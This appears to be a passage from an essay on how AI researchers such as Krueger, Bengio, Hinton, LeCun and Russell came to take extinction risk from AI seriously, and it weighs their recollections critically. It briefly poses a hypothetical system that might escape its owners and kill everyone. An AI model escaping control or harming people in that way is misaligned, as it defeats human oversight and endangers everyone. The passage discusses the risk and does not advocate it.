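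Over drinks, a colleague once asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and recalls that everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. The story is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the colleague had raised the subject unprompted and the others may have been reacting to how bluntly Krueger answered.

An email discussion from around the time of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter provides firmer evidence. Bengio had sent the group a broadcast in which he played down the danger, along with an article critical of the letter, and Krueger objected. The exchange ran to 66 replies, 11 from Bengio. By Krueger's account, Bengio blamed the worry on people reading too much science fiction, and argued in conversation that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. The whale argument is poor, since nobody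 had claimed that size alone makes a brain intelligent. But Bengio was willing to argue at length with a student, and he soon came to think the concern was valid and a few people should work on it, though not urgently. LeCun's remark that Bengio thought there was plenty of time fits this account.

Krueger also recalls that deep learning researchers dismissed Russell as a specialist in old-fashioned AI. Russell had co-written the standard textbook, so outsiders saw him as an obvious expert, but the people whose methods were taking over the field apparently thought his expertise was out of date. By 2016, colleagues no longer mocked Krueger when he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They said it was cool and went on to describe their own work.

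In his 2023 article, Krueger suggests that researchers also dismissed the danger because no safe experiment can show whether a system would kill everyone. Engineers who trust only what they can test will find such a claim hard to take seriously. He also imagines a system with a 99 per cent chance of making its owners enormously rich and powerful and a 1 per cent chance of escaping and killing everyone. Many people might switch it on, so knowing about the danger would not necessarily stop its builders.

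Krueger has campaigned on this question for years, and people who believe they were right early tend to remember their opponents as more foolish than they were. He also saw one laboratory closely and other groups mainly at conferences. His memories support the claim that young deep learning researchers rarely discussed the danger before 2014, but they can't show what older researchers, who might have read Good or served on the AAAI panel, had worked out years earlier.

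### Changes of mind

Krueger recalls that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the danger from AI in the years after Bostrom's book. Deep learning had just begun to succeed after decades as an underdog, so they had an obvious reason not to welcome the idea that its success might be dangerous. In May 2023 many prominent AI researchers signed a short statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which Krueger says he initiated. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that Hinton signed it the same month he left Google over his fears about AI. Bengio also became a committed advocate of reducing the danger.

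Russell's explanation concerns the whole field. He devoted a chapter of *Human Compatible* to experts who dismiss the danger, and adapted it as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. In Russell (2022), *If We Succeed*, he argues that AI researchers have always worked within a "standard model", in which they design a system to pursue a fixed, known objective as well as possible. He thinks this model will fail in the real world because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. If he is right, a researcher could spend a whole career improving how machines pursue objectives without asking whether the objectives were safe, which would explain how so many intelligent people missed the problem. But Russell is proposing a replacement for the standard model, so he has an interest in blaming it.

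All this testimony comes from people who know how fast AI has advanced since 2012. A researcher who has changed his mind may find it easier to say that he never thought about the danger than that he examined it and got it wrong. Someone who examined it and still thinks he was right has no change of mind to write about. Later confessions will therefore make the field look more thoughtless than it was. What researchers wrote at the time is a better guide. In 2014 and 2015, most of the sceptics argued against the idea of evil or conscious robots, which the main arguments for AI takeover did not involve.

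According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ more in temperament than in technical judgement, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". If temperament explains his present fears, it presumably also explained his colleagues' earlier calm, and neither would be a reason for an outsider to defer to them.
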